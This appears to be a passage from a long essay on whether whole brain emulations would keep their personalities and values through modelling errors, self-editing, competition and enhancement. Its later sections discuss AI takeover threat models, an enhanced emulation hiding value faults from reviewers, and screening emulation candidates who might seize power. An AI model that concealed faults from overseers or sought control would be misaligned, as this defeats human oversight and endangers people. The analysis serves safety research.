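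A drug can also change how people learn without changing how they describe themselves. Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, gave 32 healthy volunteers escitalopram and 34 a placebo for at least three weeks. The volunteers then played games in which they had to learn which choices paid off. In the standard model of such learning, a player keeps an estimated value Q for each option, updates it after each reward r, and tends to pick the option with the higher value:

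Q_new = Q + α(r − Q)

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

Here α is the learning rate and β is reinforcement sensitivity, which determines how strongly the estimates influence the choice. Volunteers on escitalopram had a lower β but about the same α. In an invented example, if option A is worth 0.8 and option B 0.2, lowering β from 5 to 3 reduces the chance of picking A from 95 to 86 percent. Tests of memory, attention and social judgement showed no significant effect, and neither did the questionnaires, apart from those on sexual function. Nearly half the people on the drug did not guess that they were taking it.

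This is an imperfect model of faulty update rules, since the volunteers learned at a normal rate and only acted less consistently on what they had learned. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* provides a closer one. In that study, 32 volunteers taking escitalopram learned less from punishment than 32 taking a placebo. An emulation with a similar fault might pass every test of knowledge and temperament on her first day, then gradually become reckless because she learned too little from her mistakes.

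The evidence on deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses through implanted electrodes, is more mixed. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (2021), Wilt, Merner and colleagues reviewed studies of three aspects of personality: broad traits, goals and values, and the story a person tells about her life. They found little evidence that traits change, but most of the studies were small, only one was a randomised trial, and few looked at anything except traits. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it also affect personality, and doctors often reduce the drugs after the operation. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues still described the effect as unclear in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025).

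Patients and their families sometimes disagree about how deep brain stimulation has changed the patient. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, 40 patients rated themselves less persistent after three months of stimulation, while their relatives reported that the patients acted with less forethought. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two patients who moved much better and complained of no side effects, but whose families reported hypomania, a milder form of mania. The behaviour stopped when doctors adjusted the stimulation settings.

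Brain injury is a much cruder change than a small modelling error, but it shows how long a new character can last. Burns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, reviewed 101 studies and pooled 17 of them. About 29 percent of patients met the criteria for a personality disorder caused by the injury. The pooled figure for any personality change was 68 percent, but it fell to 51 percent when adjusted for weak studies and to 43 percent when adjusted for studies that might be missing, so Burns and colleagues advise caution. Irritability was the symptom reported most often across the studies. Follow-up studies, many of them small, found that the changes persisted.

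A simple equation shows why emulations might do worse than people on a drug. Let x be how far some trait has moved from its original level, in standard deviations. Each week an error pushes it by b, and the brain's own balancing mechanisms pull it back by a fraction k of the distance:

x(next week) = x + b − kx

The trait settles where the push equals the pull, at b/k. If b is 0.01 and k is 0.02, it settles half a standard deviation from where it began. If k is zero, it never settles, and after ten years it has moved by 5.2 standard deviations, more than the difference between almost any two people. A patient on paroxetine still has working balancing mechanisms, but an emulation's fault could lie in those mechanisms and push her into states that no living brain can reach. Studies of patients can't show what she would be like in those states.

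### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum points out that a connectome contains no serotonin, dopamine or hormones. These chemicals can silence a whole circuit or change its rhythm, and in the worm *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. A sedative calms people without rewiring them. Two emulations with identical wiring could therefore have quite different temperaments, and Mandelbaum imagines a lively person whose upload is a "sickly sloth".

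The objection applies directly to models built from wiring and little else, such as the 2024 fly model. It is weaker against an emulation that includes receptors, hormones and the chemistry of each type of cell. Mandelbaum replies that going below the level of the neuron makes the plan much less appealing, because engineers would need far more data and a better understanding of what matters. He thinks emulation would be unfeasible if they had to copy every molecule. Researchers don't know how much of this chemistry an emulation needs, but the drug trials suggest that it would need at least some to preserve a person's mood.

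Mandelbaum's second objection concerns consciousness. Two of the three theories he considers define consciousness by what a mental state does, so a computer could be conscious. On the third, the biological theory, only the right kind of living material can be conscious. One argument for that theory, from the philosopher Ned Block, uses an experiment in which people glimpse twelve letters in three rows. They can name three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter then picks, but when asked for all twelve they can still name only three or four, so they seem to experience letters that they can't report. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory.

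If it is true, an emulation might feel nothing. Mandelbaum argues that desire seems to involve feeling, so the emulation might have no desires, and perhaps no beliefs either, since many philosophers think beliefs require desires. In that case it could still calculate, but nobody would know how to motivate it.

That last step is doubtful. Mandelbaum grants, for the sake of argument, that a computer could in principle compute everything neurons do. If an emulation's model neurons fire as the source person's would have, the emulation sends the same signals to her virtual muscles. She gets up, goes to work and telephones her sister, whether or not she feels anything. The consciousness objection concerns the emotional layer and whether there is anyone to have a character at all. Unlike the objection about missing chemistry, it gives no reason to expect different behaviour.

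He treats the lack of a body as a minor obstacle, because supplying inputs, outputs and some objects to handle is much easier than copying a brain. That is reasonable if the question is whether the emulated person could think, but a body might matter more for whether her character stayed the same.

### A virtual body and slow friends

People adjust their behaviour to the bodies they are given, even bodies they have only briefly. In 2007 Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson gave volunteers tall, average or short bodies in virtual reality and had them bargain over money. Those with short bodies were about twice as likely as the others to accept an unfair offer. An emulation could choose any height and keep it for decades.

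An emulation might also never be ill, hungry or in pain. Comfortable people tend to underestimate how strongly pain or hunger affects others, an error the economist George Loewenstein called an empathy gap. After fifty years without a headache, she could still care about sick people but misjudge what they need. She could ask for a realistic body that sometimes catches colds, but she would have to keep choosing it.

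Isolation affects some people much more than others. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. One reported symptoms of depression in most weeks, while two showed no disturbance or distress. Whoever chose people to emulate could favour those who cope well, but 520 days is short compared with an emulation's possible working life, and the men had each other for company, which an emulation might not.

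Speed would add to the isolation. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation whose sister takes an hour to answer a message waits nearly six weeks. If her sister sleeps for eight hours before replying, the wait is about eleven months. The emulation may remember her sister perfectly and love her as much as ever, but lose the habit of confiding in her. Of the five layers, social habits would probably change first. She could prevent some of this by slowing down for conversations, or by pausing until the reply came, if her work allowed it.

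### Living for centuries

An emulation running at five times human speed lives through a century in 20 calendar years, and one running at a thousand times human speed does so in about five weeks. No human has lived past the age of 122, so an emulation that ran for several centuries of subjective time would spend most of its life at ages psychologists have never observed.

Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that minds become less flexible as they gain experience, partly because tissue ages and partly because they suffer from software rot, as old programs do. An emulation's cells need never deteriorate, but he still expects it to become less flexible, lose out to younger rivals and retire, perhaps to a slower and cheaper speed.

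In 2014 Michael Ramscar and colleagues used computer simulations of learning to argue that older people are slower on many mental tests partly because they know more and have more to search through. If so, an emulation with perfect hardware would also slow down as it learned. But the brain also shrinks with age, and an emulation would avoid whatever part of the decline that causes. It would be unlikely to run out of storage. On Zheng and Meister's figures, the brain's synapses could hold more than 16,000 times what a person learns in a century, though old memories might interfere with new ones long before that space ran out.

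Research on personality traits fits the idea less well. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies in 2000 and found that people's rankings relative to one another, measured about seven years apart, had a correlation of 0.31 in childhood, 0.64 at around age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. A larger analysis by Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues in 2022 found that this stability stops rising in young adulthood. Neither result shows how open someone is to new ideas, because a person can remain the most curious of her friends while all of them become more set in their ways.

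Even fairly stable traits can change a great deal given enough time. Mathew Harris and colleagues followed up people whose teachers had rated them on six characteristics at age 14, and obtained new ratings for 174 of them at 77. Their initial analysis found no significant stability in any of the six over the 63 years. After they adjusted for differences between raters, only one characteristic, stability of mood, clearly persisted. A thousand-year-old emulation might therefore be very rigid in her methods and still have little in common with the person who was scanned.

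### Power and unfamiliar choices

An emulation's behaviour could become monstrous even if her brain stayed exactly the same. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, gives a reason to expect this in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on. Human values also formed under a limited range of conditions, and Dai sees no reason why they wouldn't fail in the same way. If people gain great power very quickly, their moral development may not keep up, and their values may produce nearly random answers. New options might also be irresistible to some part of a person's motivation, as video games already are for some people.

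Dai's argument was about powers that AI might give to humans, but it applies at least as well to an emulation. She might have to decide whether to make a million copies of herself, whether to let them outvote everyone else, and whether to delete the ones who disagreed. Her intuitions about fairness come from a world in which each person has one body and one vote. They might lead her to count a million copies who share her opinion as a large majority, or as only one person.

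Power doesn't change everyone in the same way. In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that it made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their self-image, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. That is mildly encouraging for plans to emulate people of good character, but such experiments involve small sums of money and last about an hour. No experiment has tested whether a kind person stays kind when nobody can vote them out, punish them or outlive them.

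Dai's argument rests on an analogy, and people have sometimes extended their values sensibly to new conditions. They usually did so slowly, by arguing with others who could see the results. A fast emulation would have plenty of time to think, but if she ran far faster than everyone else, she would have to do much of that thinking alone.

### Editing one's own motives

An emulation might change her own motives on purpose. Sotala notes that editing out boredom and fatigue would give her an advantage at work, though boredom also makes people give up on pointless tasks. He warns of wireheading, in which a mind alters itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. His example is an upload who fears for her friends and gives herself the delusion that they are always alive, after which she may see no reason to undo the change.

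Doctors have seen milder versions. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a man with electrodes in his brain who felt so ecstatic at 5 volts that his anxiety rose. He and his neurologist settled on 3 volts, which left him feeling about normal. The next day he asked for a higher setting to be a little happier. The neurologist refused, but an emulation who controlled her own settings could raise them without anyone's permission.

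It may also be unclear which version of a person should decide about a change to their mind. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes a 62-year-old man who became manic under brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make decisions. Different settings restored his judgement but made him seriously ill in another way. His doctors could at least ask him what he wanted while he was lucid. If an edit made an emulation permanently content but left her otherwise lucid, neither version would be obviously incompetent, and each might prefer to stay as she was.

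Small edits can add up to one that she would have refused. In a 2012 essay, *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less opposed to murder. He might accept and give the money to good causes. But the man who considers the second pill is already slightly less opposed, and so on down. If each pill removes 1 percent of what remains, 69 pills remove half:

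0.99^69 ≈ 0.50

Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to set a limit in advance and bind himself to it. An emulation could do this more reliably than a biological person by comparing the result of each proposed edit with her original snapshot instead of her latest self.

### Possible safeguards

Testing would work better on emulations than on people, because an operator could compare altered and unaltered copies of one person. Knorr's trial had about 40 people in each group. With a thousand copies in each group, the same trial could detect a shift of 1.3 points, about a sixteenth of the standard deviation, if their scores varied as much. At $15 per subjective hour, running both groups for four weeks would cost about $20 million. But copies can be unaware of their own mood, as the two hypomanic patients were, so the operator would also need to ask people who knew them well. Even at five times human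 speed, testing a very long life would take decades, so operators would probably put emulations to work long before anyone knew how they aged.

Sotala mentions formal proof as another way to check that an edit leaves a mind's goals unchanged. This suits a program whose goals are written explicitly, but nobody knows how to state an emulated person's goals precisely enough to prove anything about them.

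Shulman's remedy for drift, restarting her from a snapshot, would also undo wireheading and the effects of isolation. But she would lose any moral lessons she had learned since the snapshot, and a restart doesn't repair a faulty model. If her update rules are wrong, she will start to drift in the same direction after each restart.

Rules could require an independent review, a waiting period and a saved copy of the unedited mind before anyone changes an emulation's motives. The rules would have to allow treatment, since an emulation made depressed by a modelling error needs an edit to become herself again. They would also be hard to keep if rivals gained from looser ones. It could also be hard to decide what counts as an edit, because faster hardware or a lonelier life might change her as much as an adjusted receptor.

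Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that developers could adjust emulations' motives with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs, which he expects to have more precise effects than real ones. Existing drugs are a poor starting point, because a developer who wanted to make an emulation more honest has no drug to imitate. In two studies, psilocybin and escitalopram were each followed by changes in several traits, which many people would welcome. The uncontrolled trial reported in *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* found lower neuroticism and higher extraversion and openness three months after treatment, along with changes in several narrower traits. In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, depressed patients who took escitalopram became less neurotic, impulsive and disagreeable.

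Bostrom also warns that experiments on the motives of emulated people could seriously harm them, so regulators or conscientious researchers might hold the experiments back. Meanwhile, work on making emulations more capable might continue and produce very powerful minds whose motives nobody had learned to test or adjust. If researchers did learn how, their employers could use the same methods to make an emulation obedient before asking whether she objected to the change.

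## What competition among emulations would select for

A population of emulations could change even if no single emulation did. Suppose one emulated engineer loves long holidays, another is happy to work through them, and employers order more copies of the second. Eventually, hardly any emulated engineers would care about holidays. This kind of selection could happen when someone decides whom to scan, when customers choose whose copies to run, and when engineers decide which altered versions to keep.

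### Whom to scan

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects technicians to scan people at the peak of their careers first, and later young people, who can learn new work more easily. He compares the typical emulation to a billionaire, a head of state or an Olympic champion. He predicts that emulations would tend to be clever, conscientious, agreeable, calm, married and religious, and to rise early, because these traits go with productivity today. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he thinks at most about a thousand people would supply all the variation in values and productivity that the economy needs.

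That would be an odd population, but its members would still be human. Suppose a million people volunteer, an employer scans the thousand most productive, and conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity. On a bell curve, the top thousandth average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, so their average conscientiousness is higher by

0.2 × 3.37 ≈ 0.67 standard deviations

About a quarter of ordinary people are more conscientious than that.

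The traits selected would depend largely on who chose which brains to copy. Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, argued on Econlib (2016) that biological humans would at first control this choice and the conditions in which the copies woke up. He also expects most people, and therefore their legal systems, to have little sympathy for emulations. He predicts that a large majority of emulations would in effect be slaves, with little human personality. Hanson grants that slavery is possible but thinks low wages would leave slave owners little profit. Even so, employers might prefer docile emulations because they need less supervision.

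In another post on Econlib, Caplan criticises Hanson's habit of arguing by analogy that because emulations are copies of people, they will do what people usually do in the same situation. The analogy gets weaker with each round of selection, because the chosen thousand need not react as most people do.

### How fast a lineage spreads

Call all the copies of one source person, or of one altered version of her, a lineage. If a lineage gains 10 percent on its rivals each period, the ratio of its members to everyone else rises by a factor of 1.1. A lineage with 1 percent of the population starts at a ratio of 1 to 99 and reaches half the population at 1 to 1, so the ratio has to grow 99-fold:

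10 percent advantage: ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 periods

1 percent advantage: ln 99 / ln 1.01 ≈ 460 periods

The early growth is easy to miss. After 24 periods, the lineage with the 10 percent advantage makes up only 9 percent of the population. Forty-eight periods after it reaches half the population, it makes up 99 percent.

The economy now takes up to twenty years to double, so if a period is one doubling, 48 periods could last nearly a millennium. An emulation economy that doubled every three weeks would complete 48 periods in less than three years, but Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two. In two years, the lineage would grow from 1 percent to about 22 percent, while a lineage with a 1 percent advantage would reach only 1.4 percent.

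Emulations can also spread without growth, by replacing others. An employer can load a different snapshot onto hardware she already rents, and if she uses short-lived spurs, she can replace her entire staff at the next restart. A reader's comment on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em* argues that any company would switch to an emulation that did the same work with 10 percent less processing power. If such emulations paid 5 percent of their wages to the researchers who had altered them, those researchers would collect 5 percent of an industry's wages until someone found a better version, so many people would do this kind of research. The speed of selection would then depend mainly on how quickly employers could discover a better version and learn to trust it.

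Hanson expects competition to concentrate most wages in a thousand "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. In a population of a trillion, the average clan would have up to a billion members.

Choosing among unaltered people can't produce anyone more extreme than the people who exist. An employer who wants a worker with no need for friends or pleasure probably won't find a suitable volunteer, but could create such a worker by altering an emulation.

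### Outsourcing until nobody is left

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes two ways competition could produce ever more complex and intelligent beings while eliminating everything people value.

Bostrom's first scenario begins when researchers learn to isolate parts of an emulated mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An emulation stops doing arithmetic because she can buy it from a specialist company. Next she hires a language module to express her thoughts, and finally an "executive module" that scans her goals and runs her life. Each purchase makes sense, and those who prefer to do their own thinking may enjoy it but are less efficient and gradually lose ground. Bostrom has no objection to minds made of silicon, but he worries that this process could leave great wealth and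 enormously capable systems of modules with no conscious being to benefit.

In his second scenario, workers remain conscious but lose whatever they enjoy for its own sake. Humour, dancing, friendship and sport helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, or came from traits that did. In future, the most successful minds might be those that do repetitive work without pausing.

Bostrom argues that present human life is a poor guide to how emulations would evolve because it is out of evolutionary equilibrium. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, but hardly anyone does, because people evolved to want sex and children rather than as many descendants as possible. Slow reproduction also protects us from rapid selection for that desire, since a baby needs about fifteen years to mature. An emulation's copy is an adult immediately, so the emulations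 that most want to copy themselves would soon have the most copies.

Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as hard-to-fake displays, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and emulations don't need mates to reproduce. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities using fewer resources than any display would. Some displays also have no value in themselves, such as the public destruction of property at Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies. Hanson is slightly more hopeful. He expects emulations to show off less than people do, but thinks clans would pay their young members to do impressive things that many older copies could boast about. A billion copies might then take pride in a novel that one of them wrote, without ever writing anything themselves.

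Bostrom doesn't claim that either scenario will happen, and he sees no strong reason to assume that future competition would or wouldn't reward such minds. He also concedes that a mathematics module might have to fit its language module so closely that minds of roughly human size remain the most efficient. Whether the parts of a mind can be separated is the same unsettled question as whether a brain resembles old, tangled software. If they can't, emulations could hand over little more of their thinking than people already hand to calculators and colleagues.

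### Hanson's hard-working people

Hanson expects competition among emulations to be fierce, but he thinks they would still be people. His typical emulation is subjectively 50 or older and spends most of her time working in a comfortable virtual office, for a wage near the cost of her hardware. Compared with people in rich countries today, she values order, religion and work more and leisure and variety less, much as farmers once differed from foragers. She may still fall in love, swear at her colleagues and enjoy stories.

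Hanson expects engineers to manage only limited changes to a brain, so he thinks they could weaken an inclination, perhaps for art, sex or parenting, but would be unlikely to remove a major human capacity. The features that lasted longest would be those that support social life, embody shared standards, or are common to humans and most other mammals. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulations would mostly keep the human range of desires, even the useless ones, because they inherit the tangled code that produces them.

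Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, according to Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. If his key assumptions hold, he expects his analysis to be a useful guide in at least 30 percent of cases.

### Would workers like these stay human?

In *Book Review* (2016), on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander thinks competition would go much further. He imagines an electric-car battery company that replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search algorithm and its chief executive with software. Later its customers are automated companies too, and its shareholders are banks run by algorithms. The economy keeps growing, but nobody is left to enjoy what it makes. Alexander associates this "Ascended Economy" with the writer Nick Land and places Hanson's emulations partway between it and the present.

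Employers could alter emulated workers in three further ways. They could suppress sexual desire, which Alexander says a high dose of paroxetine (Paxil) can already do. They could apply simulated stimulants to selected parts of the brain, so that a worker's mind never wandered. They could also control a worker's reward centres. If employers can decide what their workers find rewarding, there is little comfort in Hanson's argument that slavery would be rare partly because free workers produce more. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between people altered in all these ways and the machines of the Ascended Economy.

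The drug trials discussed earlier support Alexander unevenly. Escitalopram, which is similar to paroxetine, affected volunteers' sexual function but also made their choices less consistent, so even this change may make someone worse at their work. Existing stimulants improve healthy people's attention far less than Alexander's tireless workers would need, though more precise changes to an emulated brain might do better. Electrodes in the brain can strongly affect mood, but nobody has shown that an employer could use them to get years of good legal work out of someone.

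Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that human traits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so repairing and reusing them makes more sense than throwing them out. Breaks make even motivated workers more productive, and a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who focus only on their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help maintain. Hanson points out that Alexander writes long, careful essays despite a demanding job as a psychiatrist, and says an employer would want many copies of him, much as he is. But Hanson makes this case only for the early part of the era and offers no assurances about the long term.

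His example of breaks conflicts with his own forecast that spurs would do most of the work. A spur who starts rested and ends after an hour doesn't need a break, and she has no career to protect by making friends. His reply is more convincing for managers, researchers and others whose work depends on months of continuous experience.

Even a productive trait might survive only in the form that is useful to employers. An emulated lawyer's curiosity about an odd clause in a contract is useful to her employer, while her curiosity about philosophy may not be. Loyalty is similar. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that genes and culture have already fitted people well for loyal teams, and that pushing them further would sacrifice something else, such as mental agility. That is a good reason to expect loyalty to last, but an emulation could be loyal to her friends or to the company that chose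 her snapshot.

### What the forecasts assume

| | How easily minds can be altered | How close competition is to perfect | How long the period lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | A limited set of small changes | Very close, within a system of property and contract | One or two calendar years |
| Bostrom | Eventually part by part, with parts from different minds combined | Close enough for small disadvantages to accumulate | Long enough for the fitter types to prevail |
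| Alexander | Enough to control attention, desire and reward | Employers adopt any change that pays | Of little importance, because useful changes come almost at once |

Hanson's entries for alteration and duration are hard to reconcile. At a thousand times human speed, one or two calendar years contain one or two thousand subjective years. He has argued on Overcoming Bias that even ten doublings of the economy would take at least ten subjective centuries, enough for an age of social change. That would also be enough time for a great deal of research on brains, and researchers could restore their subjects from a snapshot after every failure. Hanson doubts that studying emulated brains would even double the speed of progress in other kinds of AI, because reading someone else's tangled code teaches a programmer little about writing her own. But an employer would only have to find changes that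 made an existing worker slightly cheaper, not design a new mind, and weakening a desire is probably easier than raising intelligence.

Slower emulations would have less time to change. At five times human speed, roughly the limit for present hardware according to the 2026 estimate, an emulation would live through only ten subjective years in two calendar years. Most emulations would still be close to the people they were scanned from. Hanson's forecast of recognisable humans is therefore most believable if the era is short in both subjective and calendar time, with less social change than he describes.

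Small disadvantages would also matter only if competition were close to perfect. Employers may not know which lineage is best, and customers may want a particular lawyer because they trust her. Hanson expects common clans to discriminate against rare ones. If that protection let a clan earn 5 percent more than its costs, its members could spend the difference on holidays and stay in business. Bostrom's argument depends on such margins eventually disappearing, which might happen quickly among interchangeable spurs and slowly among well-known specialists.

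### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom considers whether people could prevent the wrong kinds of mind from arising. Checking each copy against the original would stop accidental changes, but new traits could also come from learning, enhancement or new combinations of modules. Some people alive today would gladly give up leisure if it let them multiply, and a lineage that starts with 1 percent of the population can still take over. An emulation could protect her own values by giving a trusted copy the power to reverse changes to her mind, but this would not slow down rivals who did not do the same.

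He therefore prefers taxes and subsidies to bans, which would lose the benefits of outsourcing. Suppose a system of outsourced modules produces 110 units of work on hardware that lets a whole person produce 100. A tax of about 9 percent on the system's output removes its advantage:

110 × (1 − 0.091) ≈ 100

The government could spend the revenue on what Bostrom calls "eudaemonic agents", minds that still enjoy their lives. It would need some way to tell these minds apart from systems built to look eligible.

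Wide ownership of land, hardware and companies might let such people live without competing for jobs. Suppose they and their rivals each own half of an economy that doubles every period. The rivals reinvest everything, while the first group spends a tenth of its wealth each period on things its members enjoy. After ten periods, the first group's share has fallen to about 26 percent, but the group is 357 times as rich. After 44 periods, it owns only about 1 percent. The arrangement would have to divide an emulation's shares among her copies. A scheme that guaranteed an income to every new copy would soon go bankrupt, as Bostrom says of any welfare scheme that allows unlimited reproduction.

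He would still count the shrinking share as a disaster, because the rivals would take resources that others could have used for better lives. They might also steal what the others owned, or use their wealth to change the law. Once growth ended, people who kept spending a tenth of their wealth might also become poorer in absolute terms. Private generosity would not be enough, because even if a million people all wanted enjoyable lives to continue in the distant future, each could leave the others to pay for it.

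A country that taxed its most productive minds could fall behind one that didn't, so selection would act on countries instead. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep such a policy going, because it would have no outside rivals. His definition of a singleton includes a world democracy, a stable alliance of great powers or a shared moral code that enforces itself, so the policy would require common rules but not a single ruler. But he warns that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. The case for taking that risk is much weaker if economies double every twenty years, because countries would have centuries to negotiate.

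Hanson was still presenting his scenario in 2026, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico, but in his recent writing he worries more about too little selection than too much. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that human cultures now change quickly under little competitive pressure, and that falling fertility could halt innovation after a bit more than half a century's worth of progress. In another post he is "a bit more optimistic" if human-level AI or emulations arrive first. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* explains that capitalism could select for better-adapted AI cultures, unless people protected AIs from it with extensive rights or forced them to follow human culture. Bostrom's subsidies seem to offer emulations the same kind of protection as those rights.

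Bostrom and Hanson disagree less about what selection does than about whether to welcome the result. Bostrom notes that a plague that killed every mammal would be fitter than its victims, and nobody would call that a good outcome. Hanson asks readers to consider the new era from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. Alexander grants that it is hard to object, on grounds of happiness alone, to people who love working eighteen hours a day. But the residents' approval would be weak evidence that the change was good, because employers would have selected them partly for liking such a life.

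## Whether superintelligence reached this way would be safer

Open competition could remove much of what is human in emulations, but people who hope emulation will be safe usually imagine a more controlled project. It would emulate a few decent people, check that the copies were sound and then make them more intelligent a little at a time. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this "augmentation". Developers start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and enhance its abilities, so nobody has to write a superintelligence's goals from scratch.

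### The case for starting with a person

Writing a machine AI's goals could be extremely hard. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that programmers would first need a reliable way to give the AI any chosen goal, and would then have to express fairness or happiness in terms a program could use. An accurate emulation of a fair-minded person would already care about fairness, even if nobody could define it.

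Eth also expects people to find an emulation's faults more easily and to survive them more often. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so small errors in an emulation might do little harm. Psychologists and psychiatrists know much about antisocial people, and could apply that knowledge to an emulation but not to a program with a nonhuman design. A dangerous emulation would also start with roughly human abilities, and none of the billions of people alive has taken over the world. However, people can't copy themselves, so the comparison holds only while hardware is too scarce for an emulation to do so.

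*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) suggests three uses for emulations. They could spend many subjective years on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want. Governments could permit emulations and ban every other AI as capable as a person. Engineers could also keep an emulation's innate drives and add a great deal of cortex, though Byrnes thinks this might not be possible or safe. A reviewer of the post adds that an AI could study an emulation to infer human values, even if the emulation ran too slowly for any other use.

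Randal Koene's argument depends less on good motives. He thinks that countries won't cooperate well enough to build a "friendly" superintelligence, and that nobody knows how to build one. People already live among rivals of similar intelligence, and none of them can dominate all the others. Koene wants to preserve that balance by moving human minds onto hardware where they can improve as fast as machines do.

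An emulation that cost far more to run than a machine AI would struggle to keep up with it, and might have to replace much of itself to do so. Koene also claims that a machine flexible enough to learn could not keep an unchangeable friendly goal. This is probably too strong, since a chess program can learn a great deal about chess and still play to win. If the claim were true, it would count against augmentation too, because an emulation also learns.

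### Whether the motives would survive

Bostrom himself has doubts about the safety case, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his book. He argues that people understand ordinary human minds fairly well but would know much less about how a modified emulation would behave. Programmers, by contrast, could design a machine AI to be easy to understand. An emulation might also be accurate enough to do a job without being accurate enough to share the source person's values.

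Byrnes thinks the cortex and a few other regions mostly run general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives behind friendship and morality. On his account, a team that modelled the cortex well but got those drives wrong might produce an emulation as clever as the source person but without her compassion. He suggests running such an emulation for a minute or so, before it became deranged, and asking it what felt wrong. That would reveal only faults the emulation could notice, and some patients made manic by brain stimulation had no complaints.

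Engineers may also be tempted to use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this would weaken the reason for trusting the result, because it is easier to train a system to be useful than to be good. The emulation might behave like the source person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as artificial learning rules took over. The risk is serious because the brain's own learning rules are among the hardest things to measure. The scan would have destroyed the original brain, so nobody could check how the source person would have developed.

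Even a perfect copy would then have to go through the enhancement itself. Suppose it takes 30 steps, and each has a 1 percent chance of damaging her values without anyone noticing. The chance of at least one such fault is

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

If unaltered copies reviewed every step and caught nine faults in ten, the chance would fall to about 3 percent. The early reviews would be the most reliable, because the enhanced emulation would be only slightly smarter than her reviewers. Later, she might be able to hide a fault from them. The project could instead use reviewers only one step behind her, but they might already have the same fault.

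djbinder argues that if small chemical changes can alter someone's personality, making her much more intelligent is a far larger intervention. It might also be harder to interpret than a change to a machine AI, whose design engineers control. This objection is strongest against quality superintelligence. A project could avoid much of the danger by giving its emulations more speed and more copies while leaving their brains alone, but they would then be limited to problems that human minds can solve.

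### Power in human hands

An exact emulation of Stalin would have Stalin's motives. Human dictators have killed millions of people without any enhancement. One of Bostrom's replies listed in *Superintelligence 27* is that human nature is not clearly a desirable model to copy.

*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a person who seizes control of the world with an AI that does so. Either takeover would be evidence about the character of whoever seized control. An AI that takes over may have alien values, because its developers have probably failed to align it, while a person who takes over is more likely than most to be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson adds that current AIs have learned good behaviour from their training data, whereas evolution and society have rewarded people for selfishness. But future AIs may be less considerate if developers train them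 mainly in automated environments that reward effective action.

Supporters of emulation can reply that they would choose whom to scan. Eth expects early emulations to be more ethical than average, because most people would prefer uploading someone better than themselves to uploading someone worse, and the public would debate the choice. He concedes that unethical people might pay for their own scans, and that market pressure would probably matter more than ethics once emulations were cheap.

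Testing would help, but the result depends heavily on who volunteers. Suppose 2 percent of candidates would seize power if they could. A test catches 90 percent of them and wrongly rejects 10 percent of everyone else. Among those who pass, the dangerous share is

(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 0.23%

If the project emulates 100 of them, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 20 percent. If the prospect of power attracts dangerous people, so that they make up 10 percent of candidates, the chance rises to 71 percent.

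One such person among 100 need not be a disaster if every member needs the others' agreement to copy or alter herself. A ruler who emulated only himself and his allies would face no such check. Davidson's comparison therefore applies most to secret or private projects, and least to a public one that divides power among many people.

### What the research might produce first

Emulation research could also produce something less safe than either an emulation or an ordinary machine AI. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom wrote that a crude emulation, producing a "distorted human-ish mind", would probably come before an accurate one. He expected the research to lead to neuromorphic AI even earlier.

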